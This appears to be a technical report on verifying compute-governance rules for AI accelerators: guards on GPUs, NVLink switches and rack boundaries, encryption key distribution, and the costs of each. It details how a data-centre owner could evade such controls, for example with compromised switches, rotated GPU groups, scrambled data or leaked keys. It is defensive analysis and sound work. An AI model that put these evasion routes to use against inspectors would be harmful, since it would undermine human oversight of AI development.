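What a single rack could do unobserved depends on the task. NVIDIA lists 1,260 petaFLOPS for a Rubin rack at 8-bit precision. At 40% of that speed, the rack would take more than six years to perform 10²⁶ operations, Petrie and Aarne's example of a training limit. In about 23 days, it could perform 10²⁴ operations, enough for substantial further training of an existing model.

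NIC guards could look for such work by reading GPU memory directly, which NVIDIA supports for other companies' devices. However, NVIDIA's current confidential computing blocks these reads. Petrie and Aarne also warn that an attacker might fake the answers if the request passes through several components, as it would on the Rubin rack because the network cards connect to the CPU. Memory snapshots would leave large gaps too. Copying all 288 GB of a Rubin GPU's memory takes 2.25 seconds at its one-way PCIe speed of 128 GB/s, and the GPU could send about 3.4 TB over NVLink in that time.

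### At the boundary of the rack

With an enclosure around the whole rack, guards need to check only the cables that leave it. NVIDIA gives the Rubin rack's outside network bandwidth as 32.4 TB/s, or 16.2 TB/s each way. Of that 16.2 TB/s, the 144 network cards account for 14.4 TB/s, and the other 1.8 TB/s would match one 800 Gb/s BlueField-4 card in each of the 18 compute trays. A single guard device could hardly process all this, so the "one guard" in the table would in practice be a bank of devices working together.

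NVLink encryption does not affect guards at the boundary, but network encryption does. The Rubin rack's network cards can encrypt traffic between GPUs in different racks, and a guard outside the cards would then receive ciphertext. The simplest solution is to turn off encryption in the cards and let the guards encrypt the data as it leaves the enclosure.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for the connection between a whole data centre and the outside. The guard computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of all data that enters or leaves. An auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash and have a separate secure facility check it. The guard also rewrites unused header fields and evens out packet timing, so that the data centre's owner cannot hide messages in either.

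Passive optical splitters let each side observe what the other side's equipment sends, so neither has to trust a shared processor. They work on the optical fibre that usually connects racks to the network, but not on the copper NVLink backplane.

Guards at this boundary make it harder to get the results of hidden workloads out, but they do not directly prevent the workloads, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. This may be enough to enforce a rule against training a forbidden model if the model has to leave the building to be useful. It helps less if the owner can use the model inside, for example to do research and send out only short answers.

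### What a guard can do without the keys

Suppose GPU 3 sends data to GPU 41 with end-to-end encryption, and each GPU has a guard outside it. The guards can read the data if they do the encrypting. GPU 3 passes plaintext to its guard, which encrypts it, and GPU 41's guard decrypts and checks the data before passing it on. The wires between each GPU and its guard then carry plaintext, so each GPU and its guard have to be protected by a single enclosure.

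The GPUs could instead encrypt the data themselves and share their keys with the guards. A guard can confirm that it has the right key by checking the authentication tags. But those keys would also let a compromised guard alter the data without either GPU noticing. To block forbidden data, the guard would also have to hold each packet until the check is finished.

In either case the owner can still scramble the data in software before it reaches the guard, and even weak scrambling can defeat a quick inspection. The guard's best defence is probably to accept only data that makes sense. The numbers in an AI model follow uneven patterns, while well-encrypted data looks random. Petrie and Aarne also propose that guards recompute random samples of a declared calculation; scrambled data would not match the declaration.

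A guard without keys can still limit how much data passes through it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes capping the bandwidth between groups of accelerators, called pods, so that they can answer users' requests but cannot train a large model together. The goal is to make training about 100 times slower. The inspector needs no access to the weights, data or algorithms, although someone has to inspect the cables and network equipment.

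A bandwidth limit between racks can allow inference while greatly slowing training. Cankaya and colleagues estimate about 200 bytes of overhead for each word fragment that a model streams to a user, so a limit of 1 GB/s per rack would allow nearly five million fragments a second. In the Llama example, a rack with two copies of the model would first combine their gradients over NVLink and then exchange about 280 GB each way with other racks. That exchange would take almost five minutes at 1 GB/s, compared with about a tenth of a second over 64 unrestricted network cards. Developers could exchange gradients less often, but this would probably reduce model quality somewhat.

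The same approach works poorly inside a rack. GPUs use NVLink heavily both to train models and to run them, so a cap strict enough to prevent training would also slow down permitted uses.

Guards can also record ciphertext for later inspection. For data centres that encrypt their internal traffic, Cankaya and colleagues propose that the guard hash the ciphertext and the owner store the keys. A verification facility could decrypt the data once the keys are no longer in use. This inspection comes too late to block anything, and it depends on the owner keeping both the keys and the data.

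Keeping all the data is impossible for NVLink. A GB200 rack can move about 65 TB/s, or 5.6 million TB a day. The owner would have to keep only random samples, which can still reveal cheating. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with this probability:

*1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

Using this formula, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting false reports in 0.1% of records. For NVLink, the guard would have to hash the data before telling the owner which packets to keep. Otherwise, the owner could behave well only for the sampled packets. One second of traffic at full speed is almost five times what the rack's 13.4 TB of GPU memory can hold, so the guard would have to announce its choice within milliseconds.

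### The cost of encrypting NVLink traffic

Guards that take over encryption need to process a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne's figure of about 3% of an H100's computing power comes from multiplying its NVLink bandwidth by 75 operations per byte and dividing by its peak speed:

*(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%*

The bandwidth figure covers both directions, so it includes encryption of outgoing data and decryption of incoming data. The speed is for 8-bit integers. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists twice that speed, but only for matrices in which half the entries are zero.

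The share falls in later generations because computing speed has grown faster than NVLink bandwidth.

| | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU, both directions | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |
| Encryption work, trillion operations per second | 67.5 | 135 | 225 |
| Peak 8-bit matrix speed, trillion operations per second | 1,980 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| Encryption as a share of matrix speed | 3.4% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
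| Peak ordinary 32-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 67 | 80 | 130 |

The Rubin figure uses 8-bit floating-point speed because NVIDIA lists no integer speed for it. The choice of format can greatly change the result. NVIDIA's GB300 page lists only 24 petaOPS per rack for 8-bit integers, and by that measure encryption would take at least 40% of the GPU's speed. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, it would take 2.7%, the same as on the GB200.

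These percentages indicate how much circuitry and energy encryption needs, not how much it would slow a GPU down. The peak speeds come from units that only multiply matrices, and AES doesn't use that kind of matrix multiplication. Encryption on the GPU's ordinary processing units, whose speeds are in the last row, would take all of an H100's capacity and more than a GB200 or Rubin has. One 32-bit instruction can process several bytes at once, so the real share might be a few times lower, but it would still be far more than 3%.

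Dedicated circuits like Blackwell's avoid this problem because they do nothing but encrypt. They take up chip area and power, but no computing time.

Network cards already have such circuits. An 800 Gb/s card carries 100 GB/s each way and needs about 15 trillion operations per second by the same estimate. BlueField-4 can encrypt at the full 800 Gb/s. One GB200 GPU has as much NVLink traffic as nine such cards, and one Rubin GPU has as much as 15. A guard built from today's network-card technology could therefore protect a rack's outside connections, but protecting NVLink would take 648 cards' worth of encryption in a GB200 rack and 1,080 in a Rubin rack.

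### How large to make the enclosure

An enclosure around the whole rack avoids most of this work. NVLink can run in plaintext inside it, and the switches can add up data without any keys. The inspector needs guards only at the boundary and does not have to modify the GPUs.

Repairs are the main drawback. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If that share applied to all 466, a group of 72 GPUs would have a hardware interruption about every 33 days, while a single GPU would have one every six and a half years.

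Many interruptions need only a restart. If one in ten required a new part, a sealed rack would lose about one GPU a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so the system keeps working after a few failures. Spares suit an NVL72 rack because losing one GPU does not cut off any other. Using them is harder in Google's TPU systems, where accelerators pass data along a grid. But spare GPUs do not help if a pump, a power supply or the guard itself fails.

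NVIDIA has made its racks easier to open. The Rubin rack's trays have no internal cables, and technicians can replace switch trays while the rack is running. A sealed rack would give up this advantage or need inspectors to supervise each repair.

A rack-sized enclosure also protects 72 GPUs with one barrier. To get 7,200 unguarded GPUs, an attacker would have to breach 100 racks instead of 7,200 separate enclosures. The barrier has a larger surface to defend, with openings for power, network cables and cooling water. A failure at the boundary could disconnect all 72 GPUs, though several guard processors working in parallel would reduce that risk.

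A compromise is to seal each tray separately, with 18 enclosures for compute trays and nine for switch trays in each rack. Technicians could replace a faulty tray without opening it. NVLink data would cross the backplane outside any enclosure, so it would need encryption. Hop-by-hop encryption would be enough if the switch trays were sealed and trusted too. If only the compute trays were sealed, the encryption would have to be end to end.

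### Fabrics with two layers of switches

NVIDIA plans to extend NVLink beyond the rack by joining eight racks of 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs into a domain of 576, the NVL576. According to Patel and colleagues, data will travel over copper within each rack and over optical links between racks, through a second layer of switches. They expect NVIDIA to build only small numbers of these systems for testing. The Decoder reports that a prototype based on the GB200 already works.

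A packet between two racks would probably cross three switch chips, one in the sender's rack, one in the second layer and one in the receiver's rack. With hop-by-hop encryption, it would be in plaintext in all three. End-to-end encryption would still involve only the two GPUs.

NVIDIA has not published the number of switch chips in an NVL576, but the bandwidth allows an estimate. Patel and colleagues give 1.8 TB/s each way for a Rubin Ultra GPU and 3.6 TB/s for a switch chip. If every GPU could use its full bandwidth between racks, each first-layer chip would split its capacity equally between GPUs and the second layer. The first layer would need 576 chips and the second 288, for a total of 864.

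Eight separate racks with the same chips would need 288 guards in their switches. Connecting the racks would triple that number, but each GPU would still need one guard. Chips with twice the capacity, which Patel and colleagues think likely, would halve both switch totals. Slower connections between racks would also reduce the total for the connected system.

The second layer of switches changes the case for rack-sized enclosures most, because NVLink data would leave the rack. At full bandwidth, this traffic would be up to 130 TB/s each way, eight times the outside network traffic of a Rubin rack. The inspector would need either guards fast enough for this traffic, end-to-end encryption between GPUs, or a single enclosure around all eight racks and the second layer of switches.

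Guards at network cards would miss even more traffic in an NVL576, which has room for 18 copies of the Llama model, so the copies could exchange gradients over NVLink too. Even if its 576 GPUs were no faster than Rubin's, at 40% of their peak speed they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months without sending any intermediate results through a network card.

Some larger systems still need only one layer of switches. NVIDIA's planned Kyber rack connects 144 GPUs through 72 switch chips, and each packet crosses only one chip. It would have twice as many guards as a 72-GPU Rubin rack, whether they sit on the GPUs or in the switches, and each switch guard would handle about the same bandwidth.

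## How encryption keys limit which accelerators can exchange data

An NVLink switch in an NVL72 rack can deliver a packet from any GPU to any other, but end-to-end encryption can still confine the data to a permitted group. If only GPUs 1 to 8 have the keys, GPU 9 cannot decrypt the group's packets when the switch sends them to it, and it cannot produce packets that the group will accept. Whoever hands out the keys therefore decides which GPUs belong to the group, however the switch routes the packets.

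### Forming an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne call their procedure for handing out keys "encrypted cluster formation". Each accelerator's guard has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and a private key, which only the guard can use to decrypt that message.

1. The developer declares which accelerators will communicate, using a unique ID for each device. Each direction is a separate entry, so eight GPUs that all exchange data need 56 entries.
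2. Each guard reads the declaration and lists the devices that its accelerator will send data to. For GPU 1, these are GPUs 2 to 8.
3. The guard obtains the public keys of those devices. In one version, it asks an outside governance system for permission. The system returns the keys and an approval certificate, and it can also set limits on bandwidth or time. In the other version, the guard finds the keys in a local table.
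4. The guard generates a random session key for AES-GCM and loads it into the circuits that encrypt its accelerator's outgoing data.
5. It encrypts this session key with the public key of each approved receiver and sends out the results. GPU 1's guard sends seven encrypted copies.
6. Each receiving guard decrypts the session keys that arrive. It can also check that it has approval to communicate with each sender, for instance with the certificate from step 3.
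7. It loads the approved session keys into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

Public-key encryption is slow, so the guards use it only during setup. The number of deliveries in step 5 grows roughly with the square of the group's size, from 56 for eight GPUs to 5,112 for a full rack and 331,200 for an NVL576. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a central approval service could reduce this work.

A central service would also receive details of every cluster before it starts and could refuse one that is too large. A local table only identifies genuine devices, so the guards would have to enforce a size limit themselves. The manufacturer would normally supply the table, as NVIDIA already does for attestation at sites with no outside connection. For agreements between states, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the manufacture of guards publish its own table, so others can compare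 the tables. A false entry could let an unguarded accelerator pass as a guarded one.

Whoever runs the approval service could abuse the power to refuse approval. In *Part III*, a companion report on international uses of flexHEG, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that one bloc could exploit deliberate flaws in a licensing mechanism to restrict a rival's chips. They suggest, among other things, passing everything through two security chips, one from each bloc, and locking the device if the chips' outputs differ. With such a pair, neither bloc could secretly admit extra accelerators, but either could still block a cluster.

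The published procedure makes the check in step 6 optional, but a size limit depends on it. Anyone can encrypt a session key with a public key, so an outsider could send its own key under GPU 1's name. To prevent this, a working system would need the sender to sign the session key, which the seven steps do not require.

### Fixed and changing groups

Petrie and Aarne compare this use of encryption to "fixed set", an earlier proposal for limiting the number of GPUs in a cluster. A fixed set keeps the same members, whereas encrypted cluster formation can create a new group for every job. Changing the group makes it easier to replace a faulty GPU or approve a single large job, but it can also be used to get around the size limit.

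Suppose the limit is eight GPUs per group, and a developer divides a 72-GPU rack into nine groups of eight. An hour later, the developer rearranges the GPUs so that each new group has members from eight of the old groups. One GPU's results can now reach 64 GPUs, and after another rearrangement they can reach all 72. The developer could train one model across the whole rack this way, though the GPUs would combine their results much less often than in normal training.

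The approval service could prevent this by keeping the same groups for months. Guards could also erase a GPU's memory before it joins a new group. NVIDIA's GPUs already do something similar to protect customers. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, a GPU whose session keys have been destroyed must undergo a reset that erases its data before it can agree on new keys. But a developer could save the data elsewhere before the reset and reload it afterwards, so guards would have to monitor that route too.

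Groups of GPUs that share keys must not overlap, because a GPU with keys for two groups can pass data from one to the other, at up to 900 GB/s each way in a GB200 rack. An inspector therefore has to count every GPU that data can reach through a chain of permitted connections, not only each GPU's direct partners.

### One key per sender, pair or link

Encrypted cluster formation gives each sender one key, which all its receivers share. A designer could instead assign a key to each pair of GPUs, or to each link between a GPU and a switch. The table assumes that all 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack exchange data evenly, and that each pair or link uses one key for both directions.

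| | One key per sender | One key per pair | One key per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of encryption | end to end | end to end | hop by hop |
| Keys in the rack | 72 | 72 × 71 / 2 = 2,556 | 72 × 18 = 1,296 |
| Keys held by each GPU | 72 | 71 | 18 |
| What one leaked key exposes | everything one GPU sends | everything two GPUs send each other | everything on one link |
| Share of the rack's traffic exposed | 1/72 | 1/2,556 | 1/648 |
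| Whom the key's holder can impersonate | the sender, to all 71 other GPUs | either GPU, to the other | the GPU to the switch, or the switch to the GPU |

The share for a link is 1/648 because every packet crosses two of the 1,296 links. In all three cases, the attacker also needs access to the packets, for example through a tap or a compromised switch.

Link keys authenticate the switch, not the original sender, so they do not define a group of accelerators. Someone with the key to one of GPU 3's links could pose as the switch and send GPU 3 data that appears to come from any other GPU. With link keys alone, the switch's routing determines which accelerators can communicate, so a limit on group size would depend on trusting the switch.

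Petrie and Aarne chose sender keys over pair keys because AI workloads often send the same data to many accelerators, and a sender key lets one ciphertext serve all of them. Storage matters little to the choice, since each GPU holds about 72 keys either way, which take up 2.3 KB at 32 bytes each. Sender keys help most when the switch makes the copies. On Blackwell in confidential mode, multicast is off, so the GPU has to send each copy separately. The encryption circuits could then probably use a different key for each receiver without slowing the transfer.

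If an attacker compromises a whole device, sender keys allow much more damage than pair keys. Petrie and Aarne warn that the attacker could use the device's stored keys to read or forge data from every sender that communicates with it. In a rack where every GPU communicates with every other, that means all the traffic. With pair keys, the attacker gets only the compromised GPU's own exchanges, which that GPU could read anyway.

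An owner who wanted to exceed the size limit could break into one accelerator's enclosure and give all 72 sender keys to hidden accelerators, which could then read the group's traffic and add data in any member's name. With pair keys, the violation would be smaller because the hidden accelerators would have to share the identity and bandwidth of the one compromised accelerator.

To detect forgeries, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with its private key, which no receiver has. For messages *m₁* to *mₖ* and a hash function *H*, the signature could be:

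*s = Sign(H(H(m₁), H(m₂), …, H(mₖ)))*

A receiver computes the same summary from the messages it accepted. If one of them was forged, the signature does not match that summary. An attacker with GPU 41's keys can forge GPU 3's messages but not GPU 3's signature.

The signature comes too late to stop a forgery, since a GPU in a GB200 rack that checked signatures every millisecond could accept up to 900 MB between checks. Petrie and Aarne point out that lost packets also change the summary, and a receiver that gets only some of the messages needs the hashes of the others. Signatures also don't stop an attacker from reading the data. Pair keys prevent both forgery and eavesdropping for ordinary transfers, so a designer could use them by default and keep shared keys for multicast.

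A stolen session key becomes useless for new traffic once the guards replace it. But an attacker who stole a guard's private key and had recorded the deliveries in step 5 could recover every past session key sent to that guard under the matching public key. A Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two devices compute the same key without sending it, avoids this if both sides use fresh secrets and delete them afterwards.

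### Who sets the keys in NVIDIA's confidential mode

NVIDIA uses Diffie–Hellman key exchange between the CPU and the GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's driver in the customer's virtual machine carries out the exchange with firmware in the GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* lists the 44 keys that the two sides then derive on an H100. All of them are for traffic between the CPU and parts of the GPU, and none are for traffic between GPUs.

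The driver passes some of these keys to CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs. The researchers could observe those keys by loading a modified encryption library inside the virtual machine. A customer who controls the virtual machine could probably do the same.

NVIDIA has not publicly explained who sets the NVLink keys on Blackwell. A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* looked for documentation and reported finding none. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions*, a list of settings in its management software, includes a multi-GPU mode called "NVLE", presumably short for NVLink encryption, but describes it only as "Multi-GPU mode is NVLE."

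The driver in the customer's virtual machine is the most likely source of the NVLink keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that only this driver has access to the GPUs assigned to the machine. It already has a secure channel to each of them, so it could generate the keys and distribute them. The GPUs' firmware could also agree on keys directly, with the driver only carrying the messages. The customer might then never see the keys, but someone would still need to give the firmware a list of permitted GPUs.

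Putting the customer's software in charge of the keys helps protect the customer's privacy. The hypervisor, the software the operator uses to run virtual machines, cannot access the keys, which disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. The customer has no reason to give the keys to an outsider, who could then read the customer's data.

A regulator has the opposite problem, because the customer may want to use more accelerators than the rules allow. If the customer's software sets the keys, it can include in the group any GPU it has access to, or give a key to an accelerator outside the declared group. NVIDIA's documented setup has no step in which a GPU requests approval from an outside authority. Attestation does not add one, because software in the customer's virtual machine checks the GPU's evidence and the driver then marks the GPU as ready for work. NVIDIA's Confidential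 Bare-Metal gives the customer even more control.

The operator has some control over the group, since it chooses which GPUs to assign to each virtual machine. An independent cloud company could use this to limit each customer to eight GPUs. But the limit would depend on the company's honesty, and it would not constrain a customer that owned the data centre.

In NVIDIA's reference design for confidential containers, a key broker releases the key to an encrypted model only after attestation. A regulator's broker could likewise release NVLink keys only after attestation, and only to approved GPUs. It would have to encrypt the keys for the GPU or its guard, so that the customer's driver could pass them on but not read them. NVIDIA's firmware would need to accept NVLink keys only from the broker.

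The regulator could instead require attestation that the virtual machine runs an approved driver that refuses to form larger groups or export keys. This might need fewer changes to the GPU, but it would rely on the CPU to protect the driver from the customer, who may have physical access to the machine.

### Accelerators must refuse all other traffic

Keys limit which accelerators can exchange data only if the accelerators reject everything not encrypted under an approved key. If GPU 1 also accepts plaintext, GPU 9 can send it data without an approved key, and the switch will deliver it. GPU 1 must also be unable to send plaintext, or it could send GPU 9 data even if it never accepted a reply.

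Petrie and Aarne do not state this rule in their seven steps, which load the approved keys. Their interlock could enforce the rule, but it would have to cover the GPU's connection to its CPU as well as NVLink.

Setup needs an exception to the encryption requirement because the first messages must arrive before the accelerators share any session keys. In an NVL72 rack, the guards could exchange those messages over Ethernet, which already carries the setup information for NVLink memory sharing. The NVLink ports could then reject unencrypted data from the start.

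Nertney and Mandakolathur write that anything entering or leaving the GPU "must be encrypted". A regulator needs that to be literally true, but the statement appears in a passage about taps on PCIe, and the same white paper describes NVLink traffic on Hopper as unencrypted. The paper does not specify whether a Blackwell GPU would reject a plaintext NVLink packet.

The owner can also turn confidential mode off. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the mode as a setting that can be stored on a memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset. A governed GPU would therefore have to either stop working when encryption is off or let only the guard change the setting.

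Even with confidential mode on, a customer could give a key to an unapproved accelerator and exchange ciphertext with it through the small unprotected part of a Hopper GPU's memory. To prevent this, the guard would have to hold the keys itself and block any transfer that the customer's software encrypted with other keys.

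## What a compromised switch can do

An attacker can take over an NVLink switch through its management software or through the switch chip itself. Each switch tray in an NVL72 rack runs its own operating system, NVOS, and, according to NVIDIA, the Fabric Manager, which sets up routes and divides the GPUs into partitions. An attacker who controls this software decides where packets go, and one who controls the chip, through its firmware or its circuits, may also be able to read and rewrite the packets.

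### Eight powers under three kinds of protection

The table assumes the attacker controls the chip. In the end-to-end column, the switch has no keys, every packet has an authentication tag that covers its header, and the GPUs reject plaintext and repeated packets.

| Power of the switch | Plaintext | Hop by hop | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | yes | yes | no |
| Alter data | yes | yes | no, the receiver rejects it |
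| Inject new data | yes | yes | no |
| Replay old packets | yes | yes | no |
| Drop or delay packets | yes | yes | yes |
| Misroute packets | yes | yes | yes, but only a GPU with the key can use them |
| Measure traffic | yes | yes | yes, except for encrypted header fields |
| Connect separate groups of GPUs | yes | yes | no, unless they share a key |

Hop-by-hop encryption removes none of these powers, because the switch holds the keys to both links. It can give a valid tag and a fresh count to a packet that it has altered, invented or already delivered. If the traffic is plaintext, the switch only needs to compute a new checksum. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* warns that an attacker at the switches may be able to observe or tamper with transfers between GPUs. With end-to-end encryption, the switch cannot compute valid new tags, so the GPUs reject altered, invented and repeated packets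 as long as authentication is on.

A switch's ability to read traffic matters for governance even if the data is not secret from the owner. If the switch copies a model's weights to an extra GPU, the guards' record of where those weights went will be wrong. Petrie and Aarne require confidential links between guards partly to stop owners from evading data-sharing rules in this way.

Injection could let the switch take data that the GPUs were not sending. NVLink carries memory reads as well as writes, so a switch that can forge a valid read request could collect the reply. A GPU in a GB200 rack has about 186 GB of memory, and one link could carry all of it in under four seconds. This would work only if the GPU accepted the forged request, and NVIDIA has not published what checks its GPUs make. The switch chip would also need somewhere to send the data. All 72 of its ports lead to GPUs, so an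 attacker would probably need to control a GPU in the same rack, and the owner of a governed rack already controls all of them.

A compromised switch can drop packets, and encryption cannot prevent this. Nertney and Mandakolathur put denial-of-service attacks outside the scope of NVIDIA's confidential computing, which is reasonable when the victim is a customer who would notice that the service had stopped. An owner under inspection would drop packets selectively, for example a message that lowers a bandwidth limit. Guards therefore need to stop the accelerator when an expected message does not arrive. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that needs regular authorisation to keep an accelerator running, so an owner who blocked the authorisation messages would only shut down its own hardware.

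An attacker can also read traffic by misrouting it. If someone reroutes GPU 41's packets to GPU 9, GPU 9 receives readable data under both plaintext and hop-by-hop encryption. With hop-by-hop encryption, the switch chip encrypts the packets for GPU 9 as part of its normal operation, so the attacker needs to control only the management software. With end-to-end encryption, GPU 9 receives ciphertext. If several GPUs share the sender's key, each must also check that the authenticated header names it as the destination.

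The separation between groups of accelerators depends on the same routing settings. Kalyanasundharam explains that operators divide a UALink system into "Virtual Pods" by splitting the ports on each switch into sets that cannot communicate with each other. Every accelerator keeps an ID that is unique across the whole system, so a packet addressed to another virtual pod has a valid destination. Only the switch's settings block the packet, and a compromised switch can ignore them. With end-to-end encryption, the packet would arrive but fail authentication.

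### One switch chip out of 18

One switch chip in a GB200 rack carries an eighteenth of each GPU's NVLink bandwidth, which NVIDIA gives as 1.8 TB/s in total. In each direction, that is:

*1.8 TB/s ÷ 18 ÷ 2 = 50 GB/s = 400 Gb/s*

NVIDIA gives each GPU in this rack a network card of the same speed, so a single compromised switch chip offers as much bandwidth between the GPUs as all 72 cards combined. Later racks have faster cards, which changes the comparison. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists ConnectX-8 cards, which run at 800 Gb/s, for the GB300.

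| Rack | One switch chip, per GPU | All switch chips, per GPU | Network cards, per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 50 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| GB300 | 50 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
| Rubin | 42 GB/s | 1,500 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

All figures are for one direction, and the Rubin row uses NVIDIA's current NVLink figure of 3 TB/s per GPU.

One compromised switch chip can defeat a limit on group size. Suppose a rule divides the rack into nine groups of eight GPUs, enforced by the switches. The owner puts a copy of a 70-billion-parameter model in each group and uses the compromised chip to combine the gradients. At two bytes per parameter, each GPU holds 17.5 GB of gradients. A ring all-reduce across the nine groups moves 31 GB each way per GPU, which takes 0.62 seconds at 50 GB/s.

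Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A training step covering four million tokens would take the rack about 12 seconds at 40% of its listed 8-bit speed of 360 petaFLOPS, so the hidden exchange through one chip would add about 5% to each step. Using all 18 chips would cut the exchange to 0.035 seconds, but the owner would gain little, because one chip is already enough to make the nine groups work as a single cluster of 72 GPUs.

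Reading everything is harder with one chip. *NVBleed* found that second-generation NVLink sent transfers of up to 256 bytes over one link and spread larger ones over several, in a pattern that was not consistent. If Blackwell does something similar, one chip receives scattered pieces that add up to about an eighteenth of each large transfer. Some training methods send a model's weights between GPUs at every step. If each piece took a random route every time, the chip would see this share of the pieces after *k* transfers:

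*1 − (17/18)ᵏ*

After 40 transfers the share would be about 90%, although the weights would have changed slightly by then. Altering data requires even less access, because an all-reduce spreads a single changed number to every GPU in the group.

### When all the switches share a flaw

The 18 chips are normally the same model and run the same firmware, so one flaw could expose them all. Suppose each chip has a 1% chance of being compromised. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one compromised chip in a rack is 1 − 0.99¹⁸, or about 17%. If a shared firmware flaw is the only way to compromise the chips, the chance is 1%, but the attacker then controls all 18.

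If a rule fails as soon as one chip does, shared firmware looks better within a single rack but much worse across a data centre. Among 100 racks, independent failures would affect about 17, while a shared flaw would affect either none or all 100. An inspector may be able to tolerate 17 unreliable racks, but not the loss of every switch at once. A shared flaw would also leave no uncompromised switch in the rack whose records the inspector could check against the others'.

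NVIDIA's security bulletins show that flaws in switch software are common enough to plan for. In August 2026, NVIDIA disclosed a weakness in NVOS that could leave an unintended way to log in. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-24185 Detail* (2026), an intruder could gain higher privileges if an administrator made a configuration mistake and had not replaced the default password. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24185* (2026) rates the severity 7.1 out of 10 and lists every version from 0.0 to 25.0.2.4438 as affected, so a rack with older software could have had the weakness in all nine switch trays.

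The same round of updates covered NVOS for the GB300, according to AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026). The high-severity flaws it describes were in Cumulus Linux, NVIDIA's operating system for Ethernet switches. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security urged administrators to apply the necessary updates to both systems in *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026).

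Two earlier security notices also covered NVOS. A copy of NVIDIA's February 2026 notice in Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) lists three flaws related to a management interface that NVOS shares with Cumulus Linux. In September 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council reported updates for NVOS and five other networking products. It warned that attackers could gain higher privileges, leak information, tamper with data and cause loss of service, but it listed these risks for all six products together.

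These bulletins concern management software, not the circuits that forward data, and a patched flaw is not evidence of an attack. An intruder who exploited such a flaw might be able to change routes but not rewrite packets. Changing routes would still be enough to connect separate groups of GPUs if the traffic is in plaintext or encrypted hop by hop.

The owner of a governed rack may not need to exploit a flaw, because it administers the switch, sets the password and can change the routes with ordinary commands. An inspector should worry most about flaws that let an administrator do what the firmware is supposed to forbid, such as loading modified firmware. Many chips use Secure Boot, which refuses firmware without the manufacturer's signature, but Petrie and Aarne note that a physical attack can sometimes make this check pass when it should fail.

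A physical attack has to be repeated on each chip, but if a scheme relies on switches to keep GPUs apart, modifying one switch chip is enough to connect all 72 GPUs in a rack. To do this in each of 100 racks, an owner would need to modify only 100 switch chips, rather than 7,200 accelerators.

### When the switch becomes an unguarded path

Suppose the rules put GPU 1 and GPU 9 in different groups. A compromised switch gives them an unguarded path if GPU 9 accepts what the switch delivers and the only guards are in the switch or beyond it, for example at the network cards. GPU 9 may accept the data either because it accepts plaintext or because the switch holds a key that GPU 9 trusts.

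| Guards | NVLink traffic | Does a compromised switch create an unguarded path? |
|---|---|---|
| At each GPU, holding the keys | end to end | no |
| At each GPU | plaintext or hop by hop | the guards see the data, but the switch can disguise its source |
| In the switch | plaintext or hop by hop | yes |
| In the switch, without the GPUs' keys | end to end | not between groups, but traffic within a group loses its guard |
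| At the network cards | plaintext or hop by hop | yes |

A guard in the switch offers no independent protection if the attack that compromises the switch also disables the guard. If the guard holds the GPUs' keys, whoever takes over the switch can also read and forge traffic encrypted end to end.

Guards at the network cards miss NVLink traffic even when the switch is uncompromised. Compromising the switch therefore matters only if the scheme relied on it to keep groups of GPUs apart. If the inspector already treats the rack's 72 GPUs as one large accelerator and guards only the rack's boundary, joining two groups inside the rack breaks no rule. In NVIDIA's planned NVL576, however, a compromised switch in the second layer could join racks that the inspector had counted separately.

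Guards at the GPUs are not enough on their own. If data crosses the switch in plaintext, GPU 9's guard can inspect what arrives, but the switch can make data from GPU 1 look as if it came from GPU 10, an approved partner. GPU 9's guard could require a signature from the sending guard, which would authenticate the data end to end without keeping it secret. The switch could still copy the data to other GPUs, but their guards would reject it if the signature also covered the intended receiver.

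Hopper servers meet the first condition, and Blackwell's NVL72 racks probably do too. Whether eight-GPU Blackwell servers meet it probably depends on who controls the keys in the GPUs. For Rubin, it also depends on whether the switches hold keys.

### When the owner also controls the accelerators' software

End-to-end encryption protects data from the switch when the parties at both ends want to keep it secret. In a governed rack, one owner may control the software on both GPUs and the switch between them.

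If GPU 1 and GPU 2 are in the same approved group, they can train a forbidden model even when the link between them is perfectly encrypted, because encryption limits which GPUs can communicate but not what they compute. Only a guard that checks the computation can enforce a ban on training certain models.

Keeping GPU 9 out of the group depends on where the keys are stored. If the owner's software can read GPU 1's key, it could give that key to both GPU 9 and the compromised switch. Every "no" in the end-to-end column of the first table would become a "yes" for traffic protected by that key. If only the guard's hardware holds the keys, the entries in that column remain correct.

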